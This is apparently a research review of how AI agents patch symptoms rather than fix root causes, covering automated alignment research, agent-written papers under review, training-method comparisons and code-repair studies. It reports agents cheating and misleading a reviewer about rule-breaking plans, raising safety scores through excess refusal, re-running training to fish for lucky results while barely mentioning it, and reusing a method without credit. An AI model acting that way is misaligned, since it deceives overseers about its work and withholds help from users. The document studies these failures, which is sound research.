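A positive score can combine uneven gains. On sycophancy, the winning method achieved about 68% of the possible improvement on feedback about users' work and 33% on judgements about personal conflicts. Its combined score of 26% implies only about 8% on the third benchmark, factual answers. The gains would probably have been more even if the three kinds of sycophancy had a single cause and the method had repaired it. But they may have several causes, and a model with two billion parameters may often lack the knowledge to maintain the right answer.

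### What the methods contained

Agents working on the same failure mostly settled on the same basic technique, usually the most common one in published research. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the DPO method described earlier was unusual. On two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched techniques partway through a run when another one scored better.

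This convergence was hard to prevent. Chen and colleagues started five agents from five different human ideas about jailbreaks, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the April study, by contrast, giving each agent its own loosely worded research direction had kept the search broad and raised the final score.

The agents' winning sycophancy method builds on activation steering, a familiar technique that changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. The method finds a direction in that activity associated with sycophancy and pushes a copy of the model away from it, so that the copy agrees less readily. It then trains the original model to match the copy's answers without steering, using a penalty (the KL divergence) that grows as the two models' probabilities move apart.

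This method targets the tendency to agree across topics, so it is much broader than a rule about dates or a filter for changed answers. It is still a patch if the root cause is the assumption that raters favour true answers, because it doesn't change the ratings. Training on the same ratings again could bring the sycophancy back. The study didn't test that, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

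Another sycophancy experiment compared adding examples with changing what training rewards. Chen and colleagues restricted some agents to plain fine-tuning on example answers, which the agents could construct however they liked within the usual rules. These agents proposed more methods than any other team, but their best score was 4.5%. The best score rose to 18.7% when the researchers also allowed the KL penalty, and agents that could use any method reached 26.4%. Adding examples is the easiest way to patch a model, but it achieved very little here. The researchers ran each condition once, on one model, and didn't repeat the held-out tests for this experiment.

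### One diagnosis, two proposals

Chen and colleagues print the best human proposal for deception alongside the best agent-written one. Both start from the diagnosis that the model answers a plain question correctly but gives a different answer when, for example, the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. The model already has the fact, so teaching it more facts wouldn't help. Both proposals train the model to give its own unpressured answer under pressure. The human researcher describes this as targeting "the shared cause behind all three benchmarks".

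The agent's version uses six groups of training examples. Two apply pressure, one to questions and one to passages the model has to complete. A third trains the model to correct a false fact planted in a passage. Each of these passages is paired with an otherwise identical one containing the true fact, so the model has to judge whether the fact is true and can't just learn to contradict the prompt. The other three groups keep the model's plain answers stable, keep it following formatting instructions, and preserve its general abilities.

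The agent had a reason for most of these additions. It argued that a model trained only to ignore added text would also ignore legitimate instructions, which are also added text. The additions look more like careful engineering around one idea than a patchwork. However, the kinds of pressure in both proposals closely resemble the situations that the benchmarks test. Both proposals identify a cause that the three benchmarks share, but neither explains why the model's original training left it so easy to pressure, or tries to fix that deeper cause. A deeper fix may not be possible in half an hour of training.

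### Complexity without a clear payoff

Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the complexity of the methods from 1 to 100, based on the agents' short "mini-papers." Grades up to 15 mean one standard training step with default settings. Grades up to 35 mean the basic recipe plus one extra piece, and grades up to 60 mean two or three stacked pieces. Grades up to 80 mean four or five pieces or a real multi-step process, and grades above 80 mean six or more pieces interacting across several stages.

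The agents' methods grew more complex over time on all ten failures. Later methods also scored better, so more complex methods scored higher overall. Among methods from the same stage of a run, though, the link between complexity and score weakened or even reversed. We would see this pattern if agents kept adding to the best method on the leaderboard, whether or not each addition helped.

Rising complexity doesn't prove that agents are patching, because the grade doesn't measure what the parts are for. The most common addition, found in 63% of the methods, preserves the model's general abilities, either by penalising drift from the original model or by mixing in ordinary instruction data. It raises the complexity grade, but it guards against side effects rather than suppressing the alignment failure.

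It isn't clear why complexity levelled off in April but kept rising in August. The August runs lasted at most 48 hours, compared with five days in April, so they may have stopped before reaching a plateau. The two teams also measured complexity differently. In addition, the August agents started every attempt in a fresh session, which may have made it easier to extend an existing method than to rethink it.

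### Safer scores through refusal

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so refusing more is an easy way to raise many safety scores. Chen and colleagues expected agents to discover this, so they rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model did. They ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. The scores came from Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents scenarios and converses with the model being tested, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation.

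On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted submission scored 21.6 out of 100 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. The rejected submission did better on nine of the ten kinds of behaviour, often by a wide margin. Every submission that scored between these two also failed the refusal check. Failing that check was at least part of the reason for 69 of the 73 rejections on this model and 84 of the 90 on the larger one.

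Extra refusal is a patch because it suppresses harmful answers without changing whatever makes the model willing to give them. It also makes the model less helpful to users. The agents submitted models with this problem dozens of times. Even the best accepted submissions only just passed the check for it, so some of their improvement may also come from refusing slightly more. The check caught the rest because the researchers had anticipated this shortcut, and they would have had no such check for one they hadn't thought of.

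Checks on general ability were looser in the main experiment. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The test sets were so small that the check would only have caught a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that the agents' methods worked "while preserving general capability". They later changed this to "largely preserving", which fits the results better.

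### How far the gains carried over

On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for each failure and tested it in Petri audits and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every audit, and the gains held up on the larger models. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely collected fixes for particular test questions.

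Results on the held-out tests and the Petri audit are weaker evidence against patches in general than against overfitting, because these tests can't catch a patch that covers the whole category. The researchers chose held-out tests that probe the same mechanism as the agents' benchmarks in a new scenario, subject or format. For power seeking, they used different games from a benchmark the agents were already working on. For privacy, they used the part of an existing benchmark that deals with European data protection law. Chen and colleagues also instructed the Petri auditor to target the same mechanism in scenarios it invented itself.

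The same kind of agent produced narrow patches when it had to improve one benchmark and much broader methods when it had to improve several. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark and 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark, also improved their own scores but achieved almost no average gain on tests they hadn't seen. I expect many human researchers would also produce narrower methods if they were scored on a single benchmark.

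Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a clearly better audit result. For both deception and prompt injection, the researchers audited four methods from different positions on the leaderboard. On the deception audit, where lower scores are safer, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The scores of the middle method and the winner were statistically indistinguishable. For prompt injection, the audit score improved by about 5.3 points from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle, but by only 0.4 from the middle to the top. The researchers say that four methods per failure are too few to establish a plateau.

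A separate run allowed only sycophancy methods that another model judged surprising. The winning method beat the ordinary run's winner on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was only slightly safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the same requirement produced a method that was much safer in the audits. So novelty isn't a reliable sign that an agent has found a deeper fix.

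### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours. On sycophancy, the agents' best score was 26% and the humans' was 12%. On jailbreaks, the agents' best was 67% and the humans' was 10%.

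Anthropic's summary shows a larger gap on deception, 85% against 20%, but those figures compare the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with the average human idea. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The humans also had to submit their ideas without testing them, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and partly reflects luck. The scoring rule added to the humans' disadvantage, since an idea that fails to improve one benchmark gets zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

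None of this shows who is better at finding root causes. People who could test and revise their ideas might have scored much higher, perhaps by adding patches of their own.

### A model that repairs its successor

In their most ambitious experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method, so it couldn't fix a flaw in the method itself.

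Over about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and achieved 65% of the possible improvement in a Petri audit of ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 achieved 72%. Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

That figure is hard to interpret because the agent improved its data against the same kind of audit that produced the final comparison, and it only had to deal with the failures in that audit. Production training has to deal with many others, including some that no benchmark covers yet. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. If 2,400 examples can nearly match full alignment training on ten measured failures, the agent may have found a much more efficient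 way to align models, or the audit may capture only a small part of what alignment training does, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### The question neither team asked

Neither study measured whether a method addressed the cause of a failure. The April study's outcome measure was the student's accuracy. In the August study, Chen and colleagues recorded each method's training technique, data sources, added parts and complexity, and had models rate the novelty of a small selection of them. They didn't record whether a method's diagnosis was correct or whether the method followed from it. They also didn't remove the parts of the winning methods one at a time to see which failures came back.

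They originally argued that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", whereas errors in research that is harder to supervise can go unnoticed. A benchmark shows whether the score went up, but somebody still has to work out why, and the agents' own explanations are only partly reliable evidence. Writing the mini-papers first prevents the agents from inventing rationales to fit the results, but they can still invent them beforehand.

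The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. One agent noticed that its training examples would copy the form of a sycophancy benchmark, and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern if I diversify the phrasings enough". A reader who saw only the resulting mini-paper might have mistaken a narrow imitation of the test for a general fix. None of the eight methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

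## What agents do when their research design is criticised

Referees' reports, unlike benchmark scores, include reasons, and sometimes the criticism is that a study's design can't support its conclusion. An agent that receives this criticism can qualify the conclusion, which is much like a patch, or redesign the study, which is much like a root-cause fix. The most detailed record of how agents respond comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave agents real research questions and had them collect reviews of their own drafts.

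### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on work that has no automatic score. Others have sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, but peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent the central question of a strong unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

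They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper was about a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, which affects safety because it influences, for example, how readily the model exploits flaws in its training. The agent had to find out whether developers can split a persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful differences and ignores harmless ones.

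Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had five days, later extended to six, along with $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and web access. The agents could start subagents, one of which acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The researchers also told the agents to send their drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

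The graders rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the paper on tables 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the scaffold. Both graders also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches, so a shortage of initial ideas doesn't explain the rejections.

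### One run, from the first hypotheses to the final paper

The persona question relies on a simple piece of arithmetic. Let θ₀ be a model's original weights and θ_cheerful its weights after fine-tuning on cheerful text. The difference between them is a direction in the space of possible weights:

d_cheerful = θ_cheerful − θ₀

Adding a multiple of this direction to the original weights should make the model more cheerful, and adding several directions should combine traits:

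θ = θ₀ + a · d_cheerful + b · d_formal

If traits form an orderly space, training twice for the same trait should give similar directions, and training for different traits should give dissimilar ones.

The agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tested the first, saw some positive results, disregarded the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Its main experiments used five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained. It found no such effect in an early test, so it dropped the claim and used far more computing time to show that larger models and a second model family also lacked the effect.

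After its referee scored the first draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the referee had demanded. One of them gave activation steering, the rival technique, the same training budget as the weight changes, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the final paper, the agent concedes that weight changes control traits no better than steering when the comparison is fair. The next three reviews each gave the paper 4 out of 10, a weak reject, while the number of weaknesses they listed rose from 12 to 20.

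At the original deadline, the agent reported that the paper was complete, although its own referee still rated it below acceptance. The researchers gave it another day. The agent used nine hours of that day to test a new method on three GPUs, and the method failed decisively. The agent recorded the failure and finished, having spent just over a third of its model budget.

This agent took criticism seriously enough to run a demanding experiment that overturned its own main finding. But it treated each review as a list of additions to the existing study. It kept the five traits, the small training sets and the way of measuring traits to the end, and Africa objected to all three.

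### What the AI reviewers noticed

The AI referee had found most of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues matched Africa's main criticisms of the persona paper with points from the agent's final self-review:

| Subject | Human expert | AI referee |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of traits | Hand-picked, with no principle behind the choice | Hand-picked styles that make "the friendliest possible case" |
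| Measurement | Counts words typical of a trait after training on such words, so it may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic and not verbosity |
| Training data | Small, with little justification for size or coverage | Training on a harmless tone and finding no harmful action is nearly true by definition |
| Purpose | Unclear what weight changes offer over steering | No clear positive claim about control |
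| Writing | Dense and heavily hedged | Includes a 40-line hedged passage that argues with imaginary reviewers |

The researchers chose which points to match, so the table can't show how much the AI referee missed. It does show that the agent had the decisive objections in writing. The human expert emphasized them, whereas the AI referee listed them among many minor complaints, and the agent gave every complaint similar weight. A referee that wrote "the choice of traits invalidates the main result, so fix this first" might have had more effect than one that listed 20 weaknesses.

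The AI reviews were also too mild. The referee mostly gave a weak reject to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts of both papers. Both agents cited this in their final reports, even though their other reviewers were much less favourable. The referee's repeated rejections don't prove that it can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected any paper.

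### Narrower claims in place of a new design

The agent working on tables received ten weak rejects in a row. It had considered six approaches to the alarm and ruled them all out within the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It never looked for a seventh, and instead wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal activity could beat simpler methods. Nguyen called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The agent's own referee had objected that a null result for six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that there is no advantage.

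The paper also proposed a simpler alarm that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two published methods on data that the agent had altered artificially, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes in the data. Guessing would score 0.5. Nguyen thought the alarm was either identical to one earlier method or part of another.

Both agents reran experiments, added checks and gave up individual claims, but neither abandoned its project and started again. Either could have given the question to a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts. Africa observed that as the persona agent discarded hypotheses, the remaining ones "grew narrower and less interesting".

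A caveat is a patch that can fully repair a claim while leaving the research question unanswered. If a paper claims something about personality traits in general, it assumes that its five traits are representative. Limiting the claim to those five traits removes the assumption, but doesn't answer the original question about traits in general. To answer it, the agent would have had to choose traits on some principle, for example from an established model of personality, as Africa suggested, and run the experiments again. An agent asked to repair a safety method could do the same thing by stating honestly that the method works only on the attacks it was tested against. That would help anyone deciding whether to rely on the method, but wouldn't make it work against other attacks.

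Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results to support a better story. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every instance. When results from a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding about tables, which would have made a more exciting paper, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Nguyen, who gave the lowest possible score, praised the paper's frankness about its limitations. Unlike Fei and colleagues' agents, which usually left a conclusion unrevised after finding a critical problem, these agents revised their conclusions but largely kept the design that had produced them.

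### Attempts to repair the agents themselves

In pilot runs, the researchers saw agents settle on an approach too early, so they added a rule that an agent must explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. Agents in the main runs still tested their hypotheses on small datasets, rejected them quickly and moved on to weaker ones. The rule was itself a patch, because it set a minimum time for exploration without changing the agents' standard of evidence, and the exception let agents finish exploring early.

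After the pilots, Kirgis and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 the results, the full logs and the scaffold's documentation, and told it to edit the scaffold so that the failures would not recur. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example and swapped rules and heuristics throughout. The researchers said that none of the changes seemed to address the fundamental problems.

This is one of the closest published experiments to a direct test of whether a model patches a failing method or repairs it. The result looks like patching, but the researchers describe this one attempt in a single paragraph and don't list the edits. They hadn't found a scaffold that worked either, so a good repair may not have existed. According to the same paper, Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have affected the outcome.

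A weak scaffold could also explain the agents' behaviour, so the researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped with money and time left, the scaffold had a fresh copy of the model review the paper, passed on the review and restarted the work. This time the agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It improved on the first run by finding a dataset with real changes over which to test its alarm, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. Like the first agent, it honestly reported a negative result.

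### How much two rejected papers can show

There were only two questions, and only five runs even counting the pilots and the repeat. That is enough to show that capable agents can behave this way under good conditions, but far too few to estimate how often they do.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked privately that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's, which is as much a complaint about its different approach as about its quality. Bias of this kind could have lowered the scores, but it is less likely to have produced the main criticisms, because the AI referee made similar ones and had no competing paper to defend.

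The agents also had to submit a paper, and the easiest one to write when every idea has failed is a report of the failure. This may well explain the negative-results paper on tables. It doesn't explain why the agent stopped looking for alternatives after 14 hours, since a positive result would have satisfied the requirement better.

A technical problem may have contributed. A bug forced OpenClaw to restart the session 14 times in the run on tables and five times in the persona run, and the agent lost its context each time. The researchers point out that the two papers failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts. The agents also had only six days, while the original authors had months and far more computing time. More days would probably not have helped much, because the agents left much of their budgets unused.

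In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that some of the core team consider runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. To limit the effect on their conclusions, they recruited collaborators with other views and surveyed twelve of them before the experiments. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, so rejection was the expected outcome. On the engineering, nine of eleven respondents wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

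The team couldn't agree on what the failure was. The paper calls it a lack of creative problem solving, while some coauthors prefer "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent could no longer consider alternatives to its first approach. If the problem is lock-in, developers could hand the question and the reviews to a fresh agent, which might redesign the study, but this wouldn't help if agents can't think of a better design in the first place. The experiments don't settle this because the agents rarely used fresh subagents to start over.

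As supporting evidence, the paper cites a test in which frontier models failed to improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. But *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten playthroughs. Although learning from lost games is very different from redesigning a study, the finding weakens the case that models can't use feedback on a failed approach.

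The study's biggest gap on the question of patches is that it has no comparison group of human researchers given the same six days, question and reviews. Human authors also answer hostile referees with caveats, particularly when a deadline is near, so we can't tell from the study whether agents do this more than people do.

### Adjustments presented as inventions

Training methods allow a more direct comparison with human ideas, because a new method either improves a model or doesn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a comparison by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each agent 3,000 hours of graphics-processor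 time. The agents had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

Each agent's result is the share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline that its method achieved. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a share of 15% would mean a score of 51.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading. But it slowed training considerably, and its share fell to 15% when the researchers compared methods after similar training times. Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline.

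Neither agent seems to have had a useful new idea. Sol's gain apparently came from copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 described a mechanism in detail in its write-up, but it had little effect. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). This is shallower than patching, which removes at least some failures, because a lucky run leaves the method unchanged. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

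Sol behaved differently here than in the repeat of the shadow evaluation, where it frankly reported a negative result. This may be because Epoch's task set a score to beat, while the shadow evaluation required a paper that would convince a referee. If so, agents may be more candid about a failed method when they have no score to beat, but two tasks with different scaffolds are weak evidence for this.

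SDPO is also a demanding standard, because the researchers picked a human method that was known to work. Most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail and go unpublished. A lack of ideas was not the only obstacle, since Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when it had the text of the SDPO paper. Two newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments.

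*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks across twelve areas of machine learning. In each, an agent had to improve one component, such as a training objective, and show that the improvement held in at least three settings. The agent could see the code of at least three strong human methods. On each measurement, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods averaged 42.6 because no single method won on every measurement. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after revising it. It beat the human methods in two areas, robotics and optimisation.

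Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of methods they had seen and presented the combination as new. Agents rarely added original parts, and when they did, they usually gave no reason why those parts should help. Recombination can still produce a root-cause fix, but an agent that can't say why a part should help hasn't identified an assumption to repair, so it would find such a fix only by luck.

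Giving agents more freedom and computing time made little difference. On a set of language-model training tasks, Lyu and colleagues let five agents decide how to divide their computing budget among small and large experiments, and four of them did worse than under the fixed schedule. When the researchers used an automated search to improve methods on two of the three settings, scores on those two held steady or rose while scores on the hidden third setting fell. A patch would produce this pattern, but so would overfitting. However, when strong models revised their own methods in the ordinary way, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings usually shrank. All of these models are several generations old, and an agent had at most three test runs per task.

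### Criticism before the experiments

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports all five complete runs with a more recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent chose its own questions about social problems that it could study with open data. Before each study, it sent its five best candidate questions, with outlines of the methods, to another model for criticism, which it was free to ignore. In all five runs, the agent changed what it compared or how it measured the result in response to the criticism.

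A second round of criticism came after the first draft, when Claude Opus 5.5 reran each study from its records and wrote a review. The agent had two hours to respond, and it fixed the problems of interpretation that the reviewer found. So the agent changed its design in response to criticism before the experiments, and changed what it said about the results in response to criticism afterwards. In the shadow evaluations, nearly all the criticism came after the experiments, because the referee needed a finished paper to review.

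Fujimura didn't set out to test timing, and two hours would rarely be enough to redo a study that had taken up to twelve. The agent could also avoid hard questions. Only AI reviewers judged the papers, which they rated at or near workshop standard. A better test would give the same criticism to some agents before their experiments and to others afterwards, and give both groups enough time to start again.

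## Patches and root causes in AI-written code

When developers fix a bug in a public software project, the project's history keeps the faulty code, the fix and the tests that came with it. Researchers can therefore give a model the same bug and compare its fix with the developer's, line by line. If the developer removed some faulty logic and the model kept it and built a way around it, the model may have written a patch. (Programmers call any code change a patch. Here the word keeps its narrower meaning, and "change" or "fix" covers the rest.)

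Several of the studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then checks the agent's change by running tests that failed on the old code and must now pass, along with tests that already passed and must still pass. Each task includes the developer's fix, but the benchmark doesn't use it for grading, so an agent can succeed with a completely different change.

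### What models leave in place

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, studied what they call deletion avoidance, a tendency to keep code that the intended change should remove. The term describes the resulting code and makes no claim about the model's reasons. They took five submissions from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all built on the same scaffold, and calculated how many of the developer's deletions each model had also made:

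deletion recall = (lines that both the developer and the model deleted) / (lines that the developer deleted)

If a developer deletes four lines and the model deletes three of them, recall is 75%, even if the model also deletes other lines. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the 57 tasks that all five failed, it was between 20% and 30%.

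In the solved tasks, the models edited the correct file for more than 92% of the lines that the reference fix deleted, and the correct function, class or module for 68% to 74%. They deleted only 45% to 52% of the lines themselves.

Although these averages are lower, each of the five models had a median recall of 100% on solved tasks, so in at least half of these tasks the model deleted everything the developer deleted. Deletion avoidance is concentrated in the remaining tasks, and even there a model may have found a valid fix that didn't need the deletion.

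To see what the models had written instead, Ebrahimi and colleagues had another model sort 2,358 attempts into three groups.

| What the model did with the code the developer removed | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or replaced most of it | 50.8% | 85.2% |
| Kept it and added a condition or bypass around it | 29.0% | 72.2% |
| Neither, and addressed the issue elsewhere | 20.2% | 39.6% |

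The researchers call the second strategy Guard-and-Go. It also accounts for 29.0% of the attempts that passed the tests (494 of 1,703).

They then divided the guards into ten forms. In the most common one, about 40% of those they could classify, the guard handles the reported case and the old logic still handles every other input, which is very close to the definition of a patch. Other guards catch the error and return a default value, or correct a wrong result after the faulty calculation has finished. A few redirect the problematic inputs so that the old code never runs. These leave clutter behind, but the fault may well be gone. The 29% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of passing changes that are patches of this kind, and it depends on a model's labels.

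Among passing changes that included a guard, 98% of those by GLM-4.6 were longer than the developer's fix, compared with 33% of those by Claude Opus 4.5.

### One bug and two fixes

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example from a Java charting library. The `clone` method was meant to copy a series of data points by requesting every item from number 0 to the last. For an empty series, the last item's number is calculated as −1, so the request failed.

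```java
// Original code
Object clone = createCopy(0, getItemCount() - 1);
return clone;

// Developer's fix
TimeSeries clone = (TimeSeries) super.clone();
clone.data = (List) ObjectUtilities.deepClone(this.data);
return clone;

// Claude Sonnet 4.5's fix (abridged)
Object clone;
if (getItemCount() > 0) {
    clone = createCopy(0, getItemCount() - 1);
} else {
    // separate handling for an empty series
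}
return clone;
```

The original code assumes that copying a series means copying a range of its items. The developer dropped that assumption and copied the whole object along with its data, while Claude kept the assumption and added an exception for the one case where it had visibly failed. Claude's version passes every test, but Cai and colleagues classify it as fitted to the tests because it doesn't do what the developer meant `clone` to do.

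If `createCopy` copies every non-empty series perfectly, users will never notice the difference. But whoever next changes `createCopy` will have to know that `clone` still relies on it.

### Tests that require removal

A guard can pass the tests because they check what a program does with certain inputs and rarely check whether the old code is gone. For each of 34 tasks, Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote an additional test that fails if a particular piece of code the developer removed is still there. They gave the tasks to four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) also passed the new one. Each model's pass rate fell by between 17.6 and 23.5 percentage points, so newer models also leave old code in place.

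The size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They began with tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's change, and identified the most important deletion in 63 of them. The existing tests already covered 24 of these deletions, so the researchers set those tasks aside. On a random sample of bugs, the drop would probably be much smaller. The new tests also check the source code without running it, so they reject any change that keeps the line the developer deleted, even if the change works. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected changes may be valid alternatives.

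Bug fixes usually mix deletion with other work, so it is hard to tell why a model left something in. The same researchers therefore built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks that consist entirely of deleting code. They took the tasks from real projects and chose difficult ones, each with at least three separate places to cut. Of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 79% correct, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74%, and the weakest scored 18%.

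They also gave five of the models increasingly specific help. Explicitly telling them to delete the code and not work around it changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Pointing to the right region added at most 7 points. Only showing the exact lines helped every model, adding 6.5 to 31.5 points. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 80.5% of the time, and it failed mostly by deleting too much or adding code of its own.

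The models understood the request but still misjudged where the unwanted code ended, which is a reason to doubt that asking for root-cause fixes is enough to get them. However, the task tells the model what to remove, so it provides little evidence about whether models can work out what is wrong themselves.

Training may help more than instructions. Ebrahimi and colleagues added deletion examples to the training data of a small, seven-billion-parameter model, so that these examples made up 0.7% of the text. The model's score on CanItDelete rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, which the examples didn't target, rose from 25.4% to 30.7%. But the share of tasks in which it deleted too much also rose, from 10.6% to 16.8%. The researchers present this as a pilot, with one model and one training run for each version.

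### Fixes in the wrong place

Adding a guard is only one way to miss the cause of a bug. Cai and colleagues gave 832 bugs in Java programs to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had no tools and one attempt per bug in each version of the task. Between 21.0% and 55.9% of their fixes passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and what else the prompt asked for. The researchers then read 812 of the fixes, compared them with the developers' own, and judged 590 (72.7%) faulty.

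| Error | Faulty fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code that wasn't the cause | 271 | 45.9% |
| Changed relevant code in the wrong way | 109 | 18.5% |
| Didn't compile | 90 | 15.3% |
| Repaired only some of the places or cases | 52 | 8.8% |
| Used a wrong condition | 20 | 3.4% |
| Misused an existing function | 15 | 2.5% |
| Added needless conditions | 14 | 2.4% |
| Added a narrow rule to satisfy the tests | 12 | 2.0% |
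| Other | 7 | 1.2% |

Needless conditions are rare here, whereas 29% of attempts on SWE-bench included a guard. The two teams count differently, which explains part of the gap. Cai and colleagues use this category only when the rest of the change is in the right place and takes roughly the right approach, so a guard around the wrong piece of code belongs in the first row. The settings also differ, because the SWE-bench agents could explore the project and run its code.

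Partial repairs most closely resemble patches that fix only some failures in a family. In one case, a program mishandled missing values in two places. Claude fixed only one of them, while the developer fixed both.

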